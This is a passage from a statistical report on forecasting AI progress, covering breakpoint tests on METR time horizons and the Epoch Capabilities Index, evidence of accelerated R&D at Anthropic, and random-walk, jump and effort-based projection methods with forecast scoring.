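A later reanalysis fitted two connected lines to the logarithms of METR's record horizons and found that they had a better BIC than a single line. To test how much the breakpoint's date depended on individual data points, the analyst removed a random 20% of the points and refitted the lines, repeating this a few thousand times. The middle half of the breakpoints fell between 2024.14 and 2024.35, or roughly late February to early May 2024. The 95th percentile was only slightly later, at 2024.36, but the 5th percentile was 2023.00. The date is therefore fairly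 stable for most subsets of the data, but removing a few particular models can move it more than a year earlier.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a similar break on its stitched scale. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold of 2 that the researchers had set for an acceleration. When they added sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024.

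Most of these dates come before the first reasoning models were released in September 2024, but reasoning models could still be the cause, because a fitted breakpoint can be several months away from its cause. The fit uses two lines that have to meet, so it can't represent a jump. If a jump and a steeper slope arrive together, the fit tends to put the breakpoint too early, towards the point where the old and new lines would cross. On Epoch AI's September 2026 trend lines, the ECI rises by 14.2 points a year for reasoning models and 6.4 for the others, and the reasoning line is already 4.7 points higher on the day the first reasoning models came out. Extended backwards, the lines cross 4.7 / (14.2 − 6.4) = 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024.

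A doubling in the growth of capability could also mean much more than a doubling of algorithmic progress. Take the earlier formula, (rise in capability)/k − (rise in the natural logarithm of computation), with the stitched data's average k of 0.168 and computation growing fivefold a year throughout. The results are:

- **Before the break:** 0.352/0.168 − 1.61 = 0.49, a factor of 1.6 a year or 0.21 orders of magnitude.
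- **After the break:** 0.689/0.168 − 1.61 = 2.49, a factor of 12 a year or 1.08 orders of magnitude.

On these assumptions, algorithmic progress sped up about fivefold. This is probably an overestimate, because the calculation leaves out the computation that reasoning models use when answering. The calculation still shows that a modest error in a capability trend can lead to a large error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress.

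### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The broadest test is in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well they predicted the capabilities of later models, which guards against overfitting better than comparing how well they fit past data.

It used four measures of capability: the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5; the logarithm of METR's time horizons; an index built from question-by-question results on several mathematics tests; and a similar index for WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark. These were the curves, where t is the time in years since the first observation:

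| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a new rate |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that BIC prefers to one | A new rate from an estimated date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c · ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
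| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | A rate that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at date t₀ |

Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways. The first used only models that set a record, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third carried the latest record forward to every day, and the fourth interpolated between records, so that a period with many releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

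The test then worked like this:

1. Fit each curve to the data up to an early cutoff, with at least four or five points. The cutoffs ranged from January 2024 for METR's horizons to January 2025 for WeirdML.
2. Predict the later results and measure the typical error, both for the next point and for everything within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. Epoch AI had chosen six months in advance as its main comparison.
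3. Add one more observation to the data and repeat.
4. Check the winner by dropping each observation in turn, or each 10% block of the daily data. Any curve that beats the overall winner in at least 5% of these checks counts as one of the best.

The reasoning split did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single line did best. These broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

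WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. That could explain why WeirdML shows no acceleration, but so could a shortage of data, because the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than agreement among three independent measures would be.

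The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. At the June 2024 cutoff for the ECI, a forecaster had no reasoning models to fit, and so no reason to add a second line. On each measure, several of the accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test supports an acceleration much more strongly than it supports any particular shape.

Long forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the fitted trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to METR's data and found that they described it equally well. The 95% interval for when the time horizon reaches 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033 with a straight line on the logarithmic scale, and July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic.

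Epoch AI's September rates are 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The rate for other models again depends on GPT-4 and would be about 11 without it. There is good evidence that models from late 2024 onwards were ahead of the old trend, but much weaker evidence on whether the yearly rate more than doubled or rose by a third.

### How much an alarm is worth

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tested how quickly its method could detect a future acceleration. The researchers simulated models whose capability rose by about 0.55 units a year until a chosen date and then rose faster. In a typical simulation, 600 models appeared over ten years, and each was tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The researchers combined the scores, fitted two lines with an estimated breakpoint, and flagged an acceleration if the second slope was at least a set multiple of the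 first.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubled slope within two to three months and a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner. Noise had a much larger effect, and an eightfold increase made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

The method also falsely detected acceleration in an average of 38% of simulated records that had none. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record.

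The probability that an alarm is correct depends on how likely an acceleration was beforehand. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the slope has doubled, and the method detects 90% of real doublings. Out of 1,000 such situations, 100 contain a real doubling and produce 90 alarms. The other 900 produce 342 false alarms. So 90 of the 432 alarms, or 21%, are correct. The table repeats this calculation for other starting probabilities and for the best and worst false-alarm rates.

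| Chance of a doubling before the alarm | After it, with 14% false alarms | With 38% | With 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 11% | 8% |
| 10% | 42% | 21% | 16% |
| 30% | 73% | 50% | 42% |

At the average false-alarm rate, an alarm multiplies the odds of a doubling by 0.90/0.38, or about 2.4. Even perfect detection would raise this only to 2.6, so reducing false alarms would help much more than increasing sensitivity. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it lowers a 10% chance of a doubling to about 2%. A second alarm a month later adds little, because it comes from nearly the same data.

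The researchers recommend using an alarm only as a reason to investigate. The ratio of 1.95 in the historical data raised no alarm under their rule, but it would be unwise to treat it very differently from a ratio of 2.

### Time horizons in November 2026

METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 10-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, written when METR released Time Horizon 1.1, had already estimated growth of about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once trial-and-error training took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. The November figure shows neither that slowdown nor a second acceleration.

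A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 20% faster than METR's earlier estimate of 131 days for models since 2023. But METR had changed the test again, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The January revision of the tasks had made the trend 26% steeper, so the new tasks alone could easily account for a 20% change.

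The rate also describes only part of what METR tested. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

### Anthropic since October 2025

The stronger claim of a second acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concerns only Anthropic. A small team spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate.

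The public part of the case is based on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Most of the estimates below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the 1.7 figure comes from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

| Estimate | Rate since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
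| Anthropic's index, including recent internal models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without those models | About 1.7 |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

The result depends on the choice of dates. The earlier period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it starts close to the 2024 break and leaves out most of the slower years before it. The end date matters more. If October 2025 was chosen after seeing a bend in the scores, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it treats the date as known in advance. Quandt's and Andrews's warning about searching for a date would then fully apply.

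Outsiders can't check most of the remaining evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

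The public ECI allows a rough check. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's own records rose by 13.2 points a year. The slope since then depends on which models the forecaster includes:

| Anthropic's records since October 2025 | Points per year | Relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 (four models) | 14.3 | 1.1 |
| The same, plus Claude Fable 5 | 18.5 | 1.4 |
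| The same, plus Claude Fable 5.2 | 24.5 | 1.9 |

The last row is close to METR's estimate, but almost all of the acceleration comes from two models. The row also mixes two versions of the index, since Fable 5.2's score of 174 is from November and the others are from September. It omits any records in between. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, fitted to data up to June, gave 168 for early November with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of that interval.

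The distinction between level and slope also matters for Anthropic's internal data. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump with no change in the rate when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, but argues that the internal models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit the points quite well. dprkay also suspects that some of the internal models are earlier or later versions of public ones. If so, they aren't fully independent points, and the interval around 1.9 is narrower than it should be.

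METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

### What might have caused it

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

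The best rival explanation comes from nostalgebraist, who separated the ECI by company and argued in November 2026 that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025. The two accelerations therefore happened at different companies, rather than across the whole frontier. On this view, Anthropic's acceleration came from large-scale training of reasoning models, which had produced OpenAI's a year earlier. Nobody credited AI assistance with OpenAI's acceleration, because coding agents weren't good enough in 2024.

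In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI assistance has sped up research considerably, but thinks some of the faster progress came from improvements becoming easier to find, for example through trial-and-error training.

If the cause is a one-time gain from reasoning training, Anthropic's progress should follow a new straight line, as OpenAI's did. If the main cause is AI assistance, the slope should keep rising as the models improve, and other companies that rely on coding agents should speed up too. One year of data from one company is too little to tell which explanation is right, and the redacted evidence might support either.

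The size of the change already matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets one of its thresholds at double the expected rate of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the company has probably crossed it. Plausible values for the change range from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3, so we can't tell from the public data whether it has.

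## Projecting the trend forward with its uncertainty

A forecast needs a range as well as a central value, and the range should widen further into the future. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how quickly it should widen for the cost of products such as solar panels, transistors and plastics. Their method also works for algorithms if we replace cost with the computation needed, though it suits some records much better than others.

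### A random walk with drift

In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes every year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and n_t is the shock, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of K. Shocks never wear off, so after a lucky year the next change starts from a lower cost.

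To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest value and adds τ times the average of the past m yearly changes. Each of the coming years brings a shock with variance K², so together they contribute τK². The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because it comes from only m noisy changes, and its error has variance K²/m. Projecting that error τ years ahead multiplies its variance by τ². Future shocks don't depend on past ones, so the two variances add up:

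error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m).

Future shocks contribute most of the forecast's uncertainty until the forecast horizon is as long as the record, after which error in the estimated drift contributes more. The forecaster also has to estimate K, so the errors follow Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution.

Farmer and Lafond tested this by hindcasting, or backtesting. For each possible year in the records of 53 technologies, they made forecasts using only the previous six years of data and compared them with what followed. This gave 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

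The probable reason is that good years tend to follow good years, so shocks cancel out less than independent ones would. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + v_t + θv_(t−1),

where the v's are independent. A carry-over of θ = 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly every distance. Over many years it multiplies the variance from future shocks by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or 1.9. They had to use one value of θ for all the technologies, because a record of 15 or 20 years is too short to estimate its own.

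The test probably slightly overstates how well trends forecast. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose full records showed no statistically significant improvement. Someone forecasting partway through those records couldn't have known which technologies to drop.

### The invented series, four years ahead

The invented series has 12 yearly changes up to year 12. Three are improvements of one order of magnitude and nine are zero, so the average is 0.25 and K is 0.45. For year 16, the expected improvement is 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 order of magnitude, and the standard error is

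0.452 × √(4 + 4²/12) = 1.04.

The 80% interval runs from −0.42 to 2.42 orders of magnitude of improvement. The task needs 1 unit of computation today, so by year 16 it could need anything from 0.004 to 2.6 units. Values above 1 are impossible, because the method that needs 1 unit will still exist in year 16 and so the record can't get worse. The model allows them because Farmer and Lafond built it for costs, which can rise.

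Adding the carry-over of 0.63 would raise the standard error to about 1.34. The invented series shows no evidence of carry-over, since a year without progress followed each improvement, but 12 values are too few to rule it out.

A regression line gives a much narrower range. It assumes each year's value is the trend plus a temporary error, so being ahead of the line this year doesn't affect next year's value. The table compares standard errors, in orders of magnitude, for the invented series, using yearly values carried forward.

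| Years ahead | Random walk | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.94 | 0.55 |

The central forecasts differ too. The regression line is 0.26 below the record in year 12, and extrapolating it assumes that the record will return to the line. The regression therefore predicts an improvement of 1.36 orders of magnitude by year 16, with an 80% interval from 0.76 to 1.97, which practically rules out another four years without progress. That interval is far too narrow for a series that has just gone five years between records. Farmer and Lafond also found the random walk more accurate on average for real technologies, especially over short forecast horizons.

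### Forecasting the jumps themselves

For a record that moves in steps, it makes more sense to forecast the steps. Suppose tenfold improvements arrive at a constant but unknown rate of λ per year. Before seeing any data, the forecaster gives λ a prior proportional to 1/λ, which treats every order of magnitude of the rate as equally likely. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood worked out earlier for the series, λ³ · exp(−12λ), gives

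λ² · exp(−12λ),

which is a gamma distribution with an average of 3/12, or 0.25 a year. Averaging over all the possible rates then gives the chance of exactly n improvements in the next τ years:

P(n) = [(n + 1)(n + 2)/2] · (12/(12 + τ))³ · (τ/(12 + τ))ⁿ.

The chance of no improvement in the next four years is (12/16)³, or 42%. The chance of one is 32%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. If the forecaster knew the rate was exactly 0.25 per year, the chance of no improvement would be 37%. Not knowing the rate makes both a long wait and a rapid burst of improvements more likely.

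The average is 1.0 order of magnitude, the same as for the random walk, and the standard deviation of 1.15 is similar. But the two forecasts can support different decisions.

| Computation needed in year 16 | Random walk | Jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 unit | 82% | 58% |
| 0.5 units or less | 74% | 58% |
| 0.1 units or less | 50% | 58% |
| 0.01 units or less | 18% | 26% |

Under the random walk, a laboratory that increased its budget from 0.1 to 0.9 units would raise its chance of being able to do the task from 50% to 81%. Under the jump forecast, the same increase would gain it nothing, because any improvement brings the requirement down to 0.1. A budget of one full unit would make success certain under that forecast. A regulator worried about a hundredfold fall in the requirement should be more concerned under the jump forecast, which gives that fall a probability of 26%, compared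 with 18% under the random walk.

Real improvements vary in size, so the forecaster should simulate the improvements. Each run draws a rate from the gamma distribution and then a number of improvements. It then draws the size of each improvement from those seen so far or in similar records. With dozens of small improvements, the result looks much like a random walk that can't go backwards. The choice between the two models therefore matters most when the forecaster expects only a few improvements, as with most single-task records.

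### How much of the past to use

A forecaster who suspects a recent break can discard the earlier data, but that leaves very little to work with. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that keeping some of the old data often improves the forecast, even when a break has certainly happened. Old data pull the estimate towards the old rate, but they also make it less noisy. Keeping them helps most when the break was small or recent, or when the data became noisier at the break.

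For a random walk, comparing the two errors gives a simple rule. Suppose the rate changed by d, with v₁ years of data before the break and v₂ years after it. The full record then gives the better estimate on average if

d² < K²(1/v₁ + 1/v₂).

The right-hand side is the variance of the estimated change, so the old data are worth keeping if the change is smaller than the typical error in measuring it. In the invented series, suppose someone suspects a break at year 10, so v₁ is 10 and v₂ is 2. With K at 0.45, the full record is better for any change smaller than 0.35 orders of magnitude per year. Even a doubling of the earlier rate, from 0.30 to 0.60, wouldn't justify discarding the first ten years until about three years after the break.

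In practice, the forecaster doesn't know when the break happened or how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest estimating the trend over several windows of different lengths and averaging the forecasts, either equally or with more weight on windows whose forecasts of recent values were accurate. They also advise against windows with fewer than two or three observations for each quantity being estimated. Picking the best window works if the break is large and obvious. Averaging usually does better when breaks are small, and it doesn't require identifying a breakpoint.

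For the invented series, windows covering the last 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years give rates of 0.25, 0.17, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.25, which average 0.24. This average is close to the full-record rate, but it no longer depends on whether a single window starts just before a record.

The choice of window can matter more in real forecasts. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. At those rates, time horizons would grow 6.5-fold, 3.9-fold or 3.3-fold over the following year. The geometric mean of these projections is 4.4-fold.

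Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept falling as they lengthened the window of past data from 4 years to 16, even though some of the technologies had clear breaks. That is a good reason to start with a long window and shorten it only on strong evidence. It is weaker guidance for AI, where budgets and methods have changed much faster than in the chemical industry.

### Borrowing from a reference class

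When a record is short, forecasters can also use information from similar records. One way is shrinkage, which moves a noisy estimate part of the way towards the average for its reference class, and further when the record is shorter.

The jump forecast makes this easy, because one can express the reference class as extra years of data. Suppose comparable tasks improve about once a decade, and the forecaster decides that this should count as much as ten years of watching the task itself. Adding one improvement and ten years to the invented record gives

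(3 + 1)/(12 + 10) = 0.18 improvements a year,

down from 0.25. The chance of no improvement in the next four years rises from 42% to (22/26)⁴, or 51%. If the task's own record had 15 improvements in 60 years, the same reference class would lower its rate only from 0.25 to 0.23.

The number of extra years reflects a judgement about how alike the tasks in the class are. The class should get a lot of weight if its tasks all improve at similar rates, but textbook algorithm families should get little because they improve at very different rates.

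In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster were also less predictable, with the noise K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, in natural logarithms. For a technology improving as fast as the invented series, this formula gives a K of 0.20 orders of magnitude, less than half the series' own 0.45. Using the lower estimate here would be a mistake, because most of their technologies improve a little every year, and a record that moves in tenfold steps is less predictable.

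### Weighting two trends

If the evidence for a break in the trend is mixed, the forecast can include both possibilities. For example, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes on METR's revised test. A forecast from that point could use both doubling times given in METR (2026), which are 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 131 days for models since 2023.

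1. In 365 days, the slower trend produces 365/196 = 1.86 doublings. The horizon grows 3.6-fold, to 19 hours.
2. The faster trend produces 2.79 doublings. The horizon grows 6.9-fold, to 37 hours.
3. With equal weights, the average is 2.32 doublings, which gives 27 hours.

Each trend also needs its own error estimate. The intervals below assume a standard error of 0.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.6.

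| Forecast for November 2026 | Central value | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slower trend | 19 hours | 11 to 35 |
| Faster trend | 37 hours | 20 to 66 |
| Equal weights | 27 hours | 13 to 55 |

The combined interval is wider than either of the others on a logarithmic scale because it includes uncertainty about which trend is right. The weights should reflect the probability that the break is real and lasting. A forecaster who initially gave an acceleration a 10% chance, then saw one typical alarm like those in the stitched-benchmark simulations, would put 21% weight on the faster trend and forecast about 22 hours.

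METR's actual figure for November 2026 was 27 hours, but the exact match is luck. METR published the 131-day estimate only in January 2026, and by November it had changed the tasks again.

Over longer periods, a single central value becomes less useful. After five years the two trends would be 25-fold apart, and few outcomes might fall near the middle. Averaging the horizons instead of their logarithms would then give a central value 2.6 times as high, because the faster trend would make up most of the sum. Reporting both scenarios with their probabilities is better.

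### Combining estimates that disagree

In May 2025, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, tried to estimate how fast AI software was improving. Taken literally, the evidence implied rates from under 3-fold to well over 1,000-fold a year.

| Evidence | Yearly factor | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in language-model loss | 2.5 to 2.8 | Used |
| GPT-4 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | Above 2.8 | Used |
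| Successive Qwen models at equal computation | About 4, from very few points | Used |
| Tests of knowledge and science | 3 to 10 | Used |
| Mathematics and coding tests | Above 10 | Given a little weight |
| Falling prices for a fixed score | 1,600 if converted directly | Set aside |

The 1,600 figure comes from squaring a 40-fold yearly fall in price, which assumes that price is proportional to network size and that training computation grows with the square of that size. Lifland rejected this estimate because small models often learn from larger ones, developers now train small models on far more data than the second assumption allows, and some of the gain probably came from fitting the benchmarks.

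The rest came to about 4-fold a year. Lifland then raised the rate by a third, from 0.60 to 0.80 orders of magnitude per year, or 6.3-fold, to allow for scale-dependent innovations. This can be checked against the view of two other forecasters, who thought software was responsible for about half of all progress. Training computation was growing about 4.5-fold a year, so their view implied about the same rate for software.

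Writing down why each number does or doesn't count lets readers check a judgement like this. The adjustment for scale is the most doubtful step, and Lifland was very unsure of its size. Some of the comparisons, such as GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3, already involve large models, so they should include part of that effect. The 6.3 also had no uncertainty interval, although the numbers behind it differed several-fold.

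Lifland's median estimate of a related rate, the current doubling time of METR's time horizons, fell within a year from 5.5 months to 4.5, which raises the implied yearly growth from 4.5-fold to 6.3-fold. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) bases the change on the faster trend on METR's revised test, new models that stayed on the fast trend, and further analysis of the existing data points. All three reasons depend on METR's measurements, so they are weaker evidence than three independent reasons would be.

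### Projecting on effort instead of time

So far, every forecast has assumed that progress depends on the calendar. Time passing doesn't improve an algorithm, though, and the work behind the improvements may grow or shrink. The jump forecast can count work instead of years. Suppose ten people worked on the invented task throughout the 12 years, for a total of 120 person-years. The chance of no improvement by year 16 then depends on how many people keep working on it:

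| People working on the task | Person-years by year 16 | Chance of no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | (120/128)³ = 82% |
| 10 | 40 | (120/160)³ = 42% |
| 30 | 120 | (120/240)³ = 13% |

The middle row matches the calendar forecast because the effort hasn't changed. The last row is probably too optimistic, since thirty people would duplicate some of each other's work and the easier ideas may already be used up.

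Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons. They assumed that the computation spent on experiments, E, drives algorithmic progress:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ.

A is the factor by which better methods multiply training computation, λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can settle at a constant value only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, which means that

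growth rate of A = (λ/β) · growth rate of E.

Halving the growth of experimental computation therefore eventually halves the rate of algorithmic progress. If training computation slows by the same proportion, and the time horizon is a power of effective compute, its growth halves too. The forecast is then

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth.

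Whitfill and colleagues based a projection on OpenAI's spending plans, in which computation grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI would then complete tasks that take a person a month, at 50% reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining growth happens after the slowdown begins.

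The researchers tested the power law by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stay the same. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within each combination of family and benchmark, or 95% after an adjustment for how well each model balanced size and data. Before that adjustment, the largest models fell slightly below the line. The researchers don't consider the result decisive, since it comes from only two families and most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks.

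The assumption about research is more questionable. The main model leaves out researchers, human or artificial, so AI systems that do research can speed up progress only by using more computation. METR has since reported an acceleration at Anthropic that, in its view, faster growth in training computation doesn't explain. The baseline also looks too slow. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the old doubling time of seven months reaches a month of work (about 167 hours) in mid-2028, and METR's latest rate reaches it around September 2027. Both dates are earlier than the paper's simple extrapolation gives, and both might come before growth in computation slows at all.

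Projecting on effort helps when the forecaster has good reason to expect effort to depart from its past trend, such as a planned spending cut or a legal limit. As long as effort grows exponentially over time, the data can't show whether effort or time drives progress, and forecasts based on either one agree. Projecting on effort also requires the forecaster to predict effort itself. For ordinary technologies the gain has been small. Farmer and Lafond cite a comparison in which forecasts based on total past production were about as accurate as forecasts based on time.

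### How some real forecasts turned out

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* backtests its stitched capability scale by fitting a straight line to the leading models up to the start of September 2024 and extending it over the next year. The forecast was slightly too low. Every later model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model, while none of the models used to fit the line were, so the error probably came from a change in how developers built models rather than from noise in the scores.

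The researchers deliberately chose that date because it was close to the worst possible one, so an error there is little evidence of the method's usual accuracy. A fairer test would repeat the forecast from every possible date, as Farmer and Lafond did, and recalculate the scores each time from the benchmark results available at that date. A small error in capability can also correspond to a large error in other units. By the paper's conversions, 0.1 units of capability corresponds to a factor of 1.4 in time horizon, or 1.8 in training computation.

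On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest time horizon METR had reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being under 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being over about 40. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised that to 24 because growth might have sped up.

The forecast soon looked much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, more than twice that of a model released two and a half months earlier. With ten months of the year left, Cotra, who had by then joined METR, raised the guess to more than 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*.

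So far, the January forecast has done better than its replacement. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is close to Cotra's original median. The revision relied heavily on one noisy result, the estimate for Opus 4.6, which had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Other evidence also supported the revision. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, and agents had completed some very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks.

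The revision may be less wrong than it looks. Cotra had doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to measure the true horizon, and METR's November tasks were harder than the earlier ones. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would have been around 70 hours by November, so the two tests probably aren't on the same scale. ErnestScribbler also found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The November figure could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, which covers most of Cotra's January range but falls short of 100.

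Cotra forecast that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 169 at the end of 2026, which was essentially the then-record of 154 plus a year of progress at the recent rate of 15.5 points. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November. The five-point difference is about four months of progress at that rate, though Epoch AI has recalculated the scale since January.

An error in the starting value can look like an error in the trend. For 2025, Cotra predicted that the yearly revenue of leading AI companies would grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. The starting figure, which the survey's organisers had supplied, may have been wrong, with the true value about $6.4 billion. In that case revenue grew 4.8-fold, not much faster than the forecast 3.8-fold.

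### Scoring a whole distribution

Comparing the outcome only with the median ignores most of what a forecast contains. Cotra's January forecast for time horizons had a range, and a smooth curve through its three published points puts the outcome of 27 hours at about the 58th percentile. The forecast for the capability index had no range, so we can't tell whether 174 should have been a surprise.

A scoring rule turns the comparison into a number, and it is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, so it heavily penalises a forecast that treated the outcome as nearly impossible. If Cotra's revised forecast had been centred on 100 hours with the same spread as the original, it would have given about a tenth as much probability to a result near 27 hours.

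Suppose the task in the invented series still needs 1 unit in year 16. The jump forecast gave this a probability of 42%. The random walk gave only 2.3% to a result within 0.05 orders of magnitude of no change, so it scores far worse, although both forecasts had the same average. This comparison depends on how finely the outcomes are divided, so the forecaster should decide that in advance.

For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In an informal poll, METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. If 27 hours is still the highest figure at the end of December, the first forecast will score (1 − 0.68)² = 0.10 and the second 0.29² = 0.08.

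Scores like these can also help choose between ways of measuring progress. Nguyen and Fithian used several proper scoring rules to compare their curved model of task difficulty with METR's straight line on results held back from the fit, and the curved model predicted them better.

It takes dozens of forecasts to check whether 80% intervals contain the outcome about 80% of the time, and no single record of algorithmic progress is long enough to supply them. Farmer and Lafond pooled errors from different technologies and forecast horizons by dividing each error by its predicted size, after which all the errors should follow the same t distribution. Many of their forecasts overlapped and so tended to be wrong together. To allow for this, they simulated thousands of datasets with the same overlaps and counted how often chance alone produced a mismatch with the t distribution as large as the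 real one. With θ at 0.63, this happened in 16–21% of the simulations, so the intervals were about the right width. With θ at 0.25, the average of the technologies' own estimates, it happened in about 1% or fewer, so the intervals were too narrow.
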